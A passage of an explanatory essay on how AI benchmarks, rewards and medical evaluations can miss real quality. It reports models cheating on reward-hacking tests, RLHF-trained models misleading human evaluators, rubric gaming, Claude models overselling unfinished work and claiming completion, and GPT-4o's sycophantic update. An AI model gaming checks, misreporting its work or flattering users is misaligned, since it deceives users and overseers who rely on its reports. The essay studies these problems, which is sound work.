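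The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. The paper describes a notice telling agents to stay away from the planted material, but the notice printed in its appendix only explains what the material is for. An agent could reasonably have thought it was allowed to use the material. In one case, Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had done and offered to redo the task, so a user who read its report would not have been deceived. All the rates are too low in another respect, because the software detects only the planted kind of cheating.

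How often a model cheats also depends greatly on the benchmark. When Roth and colleagues ran four of these models on two other tests of reward hacking, all four cheated in at least 78% of the tasks on one and at most 2% on the other. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark but least often on the test with the high rates. A single cheating rate therefore means little unless one knows what the test gave the model the chance to do.

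The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of attempts. InternetUA's Ukrainian account, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

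The scores are good evidence that developers can get cheating down to a low level in a varied set of situations, and that some of them have not. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores don't establish that newer models have largely stopped cheating. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan lists among its newest reports, had a rate of 8.0%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the difference could reflect the models' size or purpose as well as their age. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.9% come from different tests, so they can't be compared to measure progress.

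Even an agent that never cheats can pass its check with work that falls short. In METR's 2025 study, the model never saw the tests used to check its code, and the code that passed still lacked tests of its own and, in most cases, adequate documentation. Whether training on automatic checks makes models neglect tests and documentation is a separate question.

### What a benchmark score can support

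Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a review of coding benchmarks, explains that developers originally wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, so a model that solves the same problem differently may fail them. The problem descriptions can also leave out details that the developers had settled in conversation. Such flaws aren't unusual. Terminal Bench, the benchmark that Roth and colleagues adapted, has 89 tasks, and its designers revised 28 of them after outside review.

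Tests sometimes reject valid solutions, which partly offsets the errors METR found, but this was much rarer in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so other benchmarks may reject valid solutions more often.

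A test score is therefore fairly good evidence of whether a model can get code to do what the tests require, but weaker evidence of how much real work the model could finish unaided. In August 2025, when the best models were solving 70–75% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR thought it unlikely that they could fully resolve 75% of real requests. METR later recommended treating benchmarks as one of several pieces of evidence about usefulness.

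Comparing models with each other is safer, because a flaw in the tests often affects all of them. But the ranking can still change when someone examines the work. In METR's 2026 study, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same number of changes that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63), yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code.

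## Does training AI on checkable results widen the gap?

Unlike testing, training changes a model so that it scores higher. If the score leaves something out, training can widen the gap between how good the work looks and how good it is. In experiments, this has happened when the grader was weak or worked from an incomplete list of criteria, and better grading reduced the problem. It is harder to tell what will happen as AI systems take on more work that people struggle to judge.

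### Two ways to score an answer

In training with *verifiable rewards*, a program scores each answer by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a maths problem and four are correct. Those four score 1 and the other twelve score 0. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely, and repeats this for thousands of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this works only where there is a truth to check against.

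The check also gives all passing answers the same score. If two programs pass the tests and only one has documentation, both score 1, so training doesn't reward the model for writing documentation. The hurried doctor is in a worse position, because asking about mood takes time away from work that the manager measures. But a developer can create the same conflict for a model by penalising long answers or cutting them off at a fixed length. Documentation then takes up space that the code may need, and training will discourage the model from writing it.

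Most tasks have no known answer to check against, so developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. An answer that convinces the rater scores well even if it is wrong.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right and all its wrong answers are clumsy. Raters approve 90% of right answers, 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 40% of polished wrong answers. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would raise approval by 7 percentage points, from 55% to 62%. Polishing all the wrong answers instead would raise approval by 10 points, to 65%, without making any answer more accurate. Training will favour whichever improvement is easier to learn.

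### Did training teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a short program and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The 45 evaluators were experienced readers or programmers and earned more for correct judgements.

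Training made evaluators approve the models' work more often, but the work was hardly any more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
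| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

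The programming result is also relevant to verifiable rewards because Wen and colleagues in effect trained the model on an automatic check that covered too little. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, which resembled the checks people had written in a pilot study. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

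Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the study's code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no passages. The language model usually had no way to find the right answer and faced no penalty for a wrong one, so it could improve its score only by arguing better. When the critics reran the original training, the language model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

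Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, full passages for both the model and the reward model, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off. A tight limit on program length may also have made the programs harder to read.

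The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It does show what can happen when neither the model nor the grader can find the truth. Neither team tested the case overseers face more often, in which the model has all the material and the grader does not. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a contract may never read the contract. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has already caused this in real products.

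Training on a flawed check can also affect a model's behaviour outside the task. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in unrelated situations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

### Turning judgement into a checklist

The main attempt to extend this kind of training to work without an automatic check uses *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A grader, usually another AI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. In one version described by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

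reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot about back pain. The rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to warning about signs of pressure on the spinal nerves, 0.7 to asking about mood, 0.3 to suggesting gentle exercise and 0.9 to not advising bed rest. An answer that does everything except ask about mood scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. The model loses points for this omission only because the rubric's designer thought to include mood.

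Gunjal and colleagues had an AI model write 7 to 20 grading criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained a small model on scores based on these criteria. In their best method, the grader saw the criteria but gave a single mark instead of adding up their weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against doctors' rubrics, this method did up to 31% better in relative terms than training on an overall mark out of ten from a grader who hadn't seen the criteria.

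In a smaller comparison, models scored 35.9% on HealthBench when trained with rubrics based on reference answers, 32.0% with rubrics written without them, and 23.9% with overall marks alone. The method therefore works best when somebody already knows what a good answer contains. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, a model could do well on it by learning to satisfy checklists. The 7% relative gain on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but harder to explain that way.

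Rubrics can also fill gaps in automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Yuan and colleagues used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in maths, which a check of the final answer would miss. Researchers are also trying other ways to grade. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, compares two answers using criteria that adapt to them.

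### When the checklist becomes the target

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what goes wrong when a model trains on rubrics for a long time. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader or a stronger one. At regular intervals, they used three leading AI models to check whether the answers really met the criteria.

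With the weak grader, the model's score kept rising while the panel's assessment levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the model had just started to get credit for, the share where all three panel members rejected the credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Graders often gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion, or for a claim that the answer only implied. The stronger grader made far fewer of these mistakes, but in much the same proportions.

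Better grading didn't solve the problem that the rubrics also left things out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics in front of them, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

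The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list facts a good answer should mention, but hard to list every way an answer could be misleading. The trained model wrote much longer answers that contained more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

Only AI judges compared these answers, and they may dislike long answers more than patients would. The researchers also trained only one model in each condition. Still, the same judges reversed their preference without the rubric, so differences in strictness between judges can't explain the result. The result also weakens the evidence from Gunjal and colleagues, who used the same weak grader and relied mainly on a rubric-based test. Their rubrics included common errors to avoid, which may have limited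 the harm.

Knowing when to stop training would help, but that usually requires a trustworthy judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose using a signal from the model itself. They show the model the rubric, collect its answers and calculate how likely it would have been to give the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the panel's rubric scores, and with the weak grader it stopped rising at about the right time. With the stronger grader, it kept rising until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without a rubric. The signal can show when a model has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are incomplete.

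### Work that looks finished

Small training experiments can't show how the leading models behave in daily use. The most detailed account of that behaviour is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while reporting that they have finished. They did this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

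In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to a different way of running tasks and test the result. It wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. The model described the result as an "additive approach". In another case, a script for setting up new machines failed with error messages, and the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done everything, a model would typically answer that it hadn't. That question is quick to ask, but the user has to think of it.

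Greenblatt suggests that graders in training couldn't properly judge difficult tasks, so models learned that skipping a tricky part without mentioning it was often rewarded. This explanation fits the experiments with rubrics, but it is a guess about training that outsiders can't inspect. Greenblatt doesn't interpret the behavior as deliberate sabotage and acknowledges that some failures may be due to a lack of ability.

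The account rests mainly on Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and partly on other users' impressions. Greenblatt often ran these models for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they could do. Someone who works closely with a model on ordinary software would probably see much less of this behaviour. The account is good evidence that the problem exists but gives little idea of how common it is.

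Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similarly demanding work, or at least no longer be a leading obstacle, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.

The year runs until April 2027, and newer models give only partial evidence so far. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin. Greenblatt, who hadn't used it, guessed from Anthropic's documents that it was only somewhat better on these problems. One reason was that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to, much like earlier models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 later rarely cheated on Gray Swan's test, which supports the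 more optimistic forecasts, although the two tests aren't comparable. But an automated test for cheating can't show whether a model still oversells a research plan that only an expert could judge.

### Will measurable goals crowd out the rest?

Some researchers expect the gap to become a problem for society. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping that person work out whom to vote for. A campaign can try thousands of messages and keep those that win votes. Trial and error works much less well for helping someone decide, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it should speed up progress on measurable goals more than on goals that are hard to measure.

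Christiano expects that people will at first notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might start suppressing them, and the city could respond by also surveying residents. As the systems become more complex, however, people would need AI to find and fix such problems, and they would have to judge that AI by measurable results too. In the end, police might create a false sense of security, and companies might profit by manipulating customers. People could be getting richer all the while, so they might never all agree that something has gone wrong. The incomplete-proxy theorem formalizes one part of this argument, but it doesn't show that people would fail to step in.

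Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn a similar concern into an economic model. For each task, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's pay × time until the truth is known / expert's experience.

Firms automate a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, but they can afford to verify the AI's work only when a check costs less than they are willing to pay. Suppose a worker charges $200 for a task that AI can do for $500. If computing power grows tenfold, the AI's cost falls to $50 and firms switch to AI. But an expert's check still costs $400 and firms will pay at most $300, so they can't afford to verify the work.

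The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen because computing power grows quickly while human time does not. Human experience may even shrink, since people become experts by doing the routine work that AI takes over first. Competition would still push firms to use unchecked AI work, and some of the harm would fall on other people.

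The gap is an imperfect measure of this danger. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody checks any of the AI's work. The model also has a figure that captures this problem, the *verifiable share*. It counts only tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, so in this example it is zero.

The model predicts a wider gap largely because, in its two cost formulas, more computing power lowers the cost of doing the work but not the cost of checking it. If AI tools let the expert check ten times as fast, the $400 check would cost $40, which the firm could easily afford. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could help checking keep up with automation, and they recommend investing in them. But they warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. The model is most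 useful for showing that we should measure whether the cost of checking falls as fast as the cost of doing the work.

### Would smarter agents serve people worse?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that losses from poor oversight probably grow roughly in line with the work done. Economists have studied these losses for decades. They arise when an employer, or *principal*, can't see everything an agent knows and does, so the agent can gain at the principal's expense and deliver less than a perfect agent would. If AI agents do twice as much for us, we may lose twice as much to poor oversight, but we also gain twice as much from their work.

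Hanson adds that nothing in this research suggests that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of the models already assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically predict modest losses. A rich twelve-year-old wouldn't obviously do worse by hiring a more capable adviser to manage a fortune. Hanson therefore argues that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why, and that even if the problem is real, it may be better to wait until people know what the systems will be like before working on it.

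Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which is part of this research, partly supports both sides. In the model, the bonus does the kind of damage Christiano fears, but the employer knows this and can choose not to pay it. The losses would become as large as Christiano suggests only if overseers didn't know what they were losing or couldn't change course.

Christiano replied to Hanson that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal. If an agent understands things that its principal can't work out, the effect is much like hiding information from the principal, which economists agree is costly. Competition could also force a principal to rely on such an agent, just as a child king has to rely on advisers whose plans he can't follow once the neighbouring kingdom has brilliant advisers. Christiano also worried less about people becoming poorer than about their losing influence over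 the future.

Hanson countered that some models do pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't predict huge losses. But such models are rare, and results in this field depend heavily on the details of each model. Most also assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent might take. Because they assume there will be no nasty surprises, they aren't evidence that such surprises are unlikely. The research gives little reason to expect a disaster, but it doesn't rule one out. It also suggests that, because AI agents are easy to copy, competition between them could limit what any one of them gains at people's expense.

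### Will people notice and fix it?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes three objections to Christiano's scenario. The first is that people usually notice when a new tool solves the wrong problem. Around 1950, the mathematician George Dantzig used a new optimisation method to plan his own diet, and the computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 stock cubes a day. He gave up after a few more attempts and ate sensibly. Computers have since transformed the work they do well, but people still value love and justice.

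But rejecting 500 gallons of vinegar takes no expertise. If the computer had suggested a pleasant menu that lacked one vitamin, Dantzig might have followed it for years. The story is good evidence that people correct obvious failures, but weak evidence that they correct hidden ones. Dantzig could also easily ignore the computer, which would be harder for a society if AI ran most of its economy.

The post's second objection is that the harm should have begun to appear by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already widely used. The experiments with rubrics and Greenblatt's account now provide some evidence of the mechanism, though not of harm on the scale that Christiano describes. The third objection is that AI has many weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data, so it isn't clear why its dependence on measurable goals should matter most. One answer is that developers can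 easily see when a model fails for lack of data and have good reason to fix it, whereas a failure caused by a wrong measure may look like success.

Commercial pressure may solve part of the problem. Customers complain about software that doesn't work and switch to a competitor, so developers benefit from training models to finish the job and report problems honestly. Greenblatt expects this pressure to fix the most noticeable failures fairly quickly, but doubts it will be enough to fix the rest. For example, a company might collect better training data for the tasks it sells most without improving the model's work on confusing research questions. More general training methods could improve both kinds of work.

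Customers can reward a developer only for improvements they can recognise. A clinic that buys an AI system to interview patients would soon complain if the system lost appointments, but probably wouldn't if it never asked patients about their mood.

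## What do tests of medical and mental-health AI miss?

The patient with back pain might describe it to a chatbot instead of the hurried doctor. The chatbot has time to ask about her mood, but if it doesn't, she probably won't notice, just as she didn't with the doctor. Testers could detect the failure by interviewing her themselves, but it is much cheaper to mark the chatbot's written answer or ask her whether she liked it. A high mark or her approval shows that the chatbot helped her only if that measure follows her health.

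### Predicting costs instead of illness

This problem in medical AI predates chatbots. Health systems use prediction algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used one, typical of algorithms that affect millions of patients. It based each patient's risk score on the predicted cost of their care, which health systems treated as a sign of how sick the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

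Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the first will cost $10,000 next year and the second only $6,000, because the second finds it harder to see a doctor. An algorithm that predicts both costs exactly will rank the second patient as healthier, yet it will get a perfect score when tested against the actual bills. The study estimated that correcting the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

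Missed illness can distort costs in the same way. If no doctor recognises a patient's depression, nobody bills for treating it, and the algorithm may rate her as healthier than she is. If she repeatedly sees doctors about back pain, the cost of those visits would only partly offset the error.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

Rubric benchmarks such as HealthBench are a better proxy for good care than medical bills are. They measure whether an answer contains what doctors listed, but they don't test the assumption that a patient who received that answer would be better off.

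In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harm AI advice could do. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that all three rated 9 counted as a potentially severe error, as did recommending one that all three rated 1.

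The researchers tested 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was safer than no advice. But doing nothing omits every needed step, so a severe omission was possible only in that 37%. If omissions account for about 20 of the weakest system's 24.6 percentage points, it left out something vital in more than half of those cases.

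These rates don't measure how many patients AI advice harms, because they apply only if a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. The AI grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

The benchmark may also fail to catch some omissions. The researchers built the list of actions by asking eight AI models for suggestions, which doctors then merged and checked. If none of the eight suggested asking about mood, that action may not be on the list. The researchers also added missing details to the cases so that specialists could judge them, whereas a chatbot talking to a patient has to ask for such details.

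Results also depend on how testers define harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. This range isn't comparable with Wu's because the two studies used different questions and definitions of harm.

If a test counts only dangerous statements, a model can get full marks by saying very little. *IatroBench* (2026) therefore scores the harm from omissions separately, from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, which means helping people take a risk more safely, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini models averaged 0.2 and an Opus model scored 0. In another group of ten scenarios, GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 0 to 2, much like those of most of the other models, so an overall average could hide a serious gap like the one in the harm-reduction scenario.

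### Doctors who leave out the AI's suggestions

A model's score when working alone doesn't show how well people do when they use the model. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. The doctors worked without AI on two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 on two, and could use any resource they liked on the other two. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

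Doctors who used the chat sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had made. If they had added all of them, the revised plans would have scored higher than both the originals and the AI's. So the doctors and the AI made different mistakes, and each could have corrected some of the other's.

The study measured written plans, though, and nobody carried them out. A doctor who left out a recommendation may have overlooked it, disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to write down. Only overlooking it is clearly a failure. A patient using a chatbot at home has a harder task than these doctors, because she has less medical knowledge for judging which advice matters and may not know which facts to mention.

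### Better notes, but healthier patients?

To find out whether AI advice improves health, researchers have to follow patients afterward. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes such evidence from real clinics as limited, particularly in poorer countries. Its trial and an earlier study tested the same kind of decision-support tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training instead of a full medical degree.

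The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice.

The earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits, and Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and followed about 9,700 patients for 14 days. Their main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis discovered.

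| Outcome, with the tool compared to without | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, judged from the notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment, judged from the notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% |
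| Patients' satisfaction | | Same median score |

Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant. In the trial, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. For every 1,000 patients, the tool could have prevented up to 13 failures or caused one extra failure.

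The tool may have improved the notes more than the care, which is one explanation for the gap between notes and health. Reviewers in the first study saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Some may have asked patients more questions, while others may only have recorded more of what they already asked. This uncertainty matters most for the largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors.

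The tool looked even better when AI models, rather than doctors, reviewed the notes. GPT-4.1's reviews showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors' reviews showed a 13% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may be responsible, because one AI model was grading notes that another had helped to shape. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so the doctors' lower figure isn't necessarily the right one.

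Penda's managers also tracked how often visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and told clinicians how they ranked. The rate fell to about 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. Alert color was a useful proxy for treatment quality, but a green alert did not prove that treatment was good. Doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits whose final treatment alert was green, compared with 68% of those where it was red.

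Another explanation is that care did improve, but the health measures were too crude to show it. The first study's results imply that clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in about 57% of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone still felt unwell. Most of these patients evidently got better despite any errors. About 60% of patients didn't answer, so their health is unknown.

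Poor care could even look good when judged by what patients did after a visit. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they felt they needed. They made this comparison after the fact, but it is a reason not to judge a clinic by how many patients go elsewhere.

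Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Rare benefits are as hard to detect as rare harms. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult. A case like that matters greatly to the family but hardly changes an average over thousands of patients.

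The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely in these clinics, which already audited their care regularly. It can't rule out benefits that take years, such as fewer strokes from treating high blood pressure, though it found no increase in diagnoses of high blood pressure. OpenAI paid for the first study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

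Neither study checked patients independently for depression. If the woman with back pain had visited Penda, she could have told the caller that her back was better, and the researchers would have counted the visit as a success. The tool might not have helped her either, because it receives only what the clinician types. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents that the tool couldn't have prevented, because the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left early.

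### An update that users liked

Chatbot developers can learn within days whether users like a new version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

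One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change looked beneficial by itself. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results.

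The company measured whether people liked the answers and assumed that answers people liked were good for them. That is reasonable for a recipe or a holiday plan, but it fails for someone who is angry with a relative and wants encouragement to cut off contact. That person may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, but the rating will stay positive.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing it on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, a problem that changes the tone of many conversations can become apparent quickly. If the model had instead encouraged only one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, two days of monitoring might have missed it.

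OpenAI has since promised to take testers' impressions more seriously and to block a release over them even when user ratings look good. This policy would have prevented the mistake. But the company doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to tell how many good updates it would delay.

### Counting conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the first figure came to about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

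OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a great deal. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and an automatic detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so counting the flags would give a rate of 1.1% instead of 0.15%. Halving the detector's rate of false alarms would then cut the count by almost half, even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

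A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. Human reviewers can check the flagged conversations, but they would have to read many thousands of ordinary ones to find those the detector missed. Even clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable.

Real cases are so rare that OpenAI also tests its models on conversations where they are likely to fail. In a set of more than 1,000 about self-harm and suicide, 91% of an updated GPT-5's answers met the company's standards, as scored by an automatic grader, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because these conversations were chosen for their difficulty, the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. Applying 9% to the 1.2 million users would give about 108,000 people receiving a bad answer each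 week, which is probably too high.

OpenAI also estimates that answers falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm became 65% less common in real use. This is encouraging, and clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations also preferred the new model's to GPT-4o's. But all of these results concern what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI plausibly assumes that answers its clinical advisers approve of make users safer, but the results don't show whether users called a helpline, saw a doctor or felt better a week later.

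The estimates also depend on what users reveal. A depressed person who asks ChatGPT only about back pain gives no explicit sign of suicidal planning, so the 0.15% doesn't include her. Doctors miss about half of depression cases even though they can see the patient's face. OpenAI's figures don't show the share of cases ChatGPT misses, because nobody independently assessed its users.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

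Utah has begun a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system itself decides whether to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and later a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* lists prompt refills, patient satisfaction, cost and safety among the criteria for judging the pilot.

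Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The significance of that figure depends on how often physicians refuse to renew a prescription. If they would approve 98% of renewal requests, a system that approved every request would match them 98% of the time and miss every patient who should have stopped taking the drug.

A doctor has already chosen the drug when a prescription comes up for renewal. Suppose a state went further and let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would have to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review decisions after the prescriptions were issued, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

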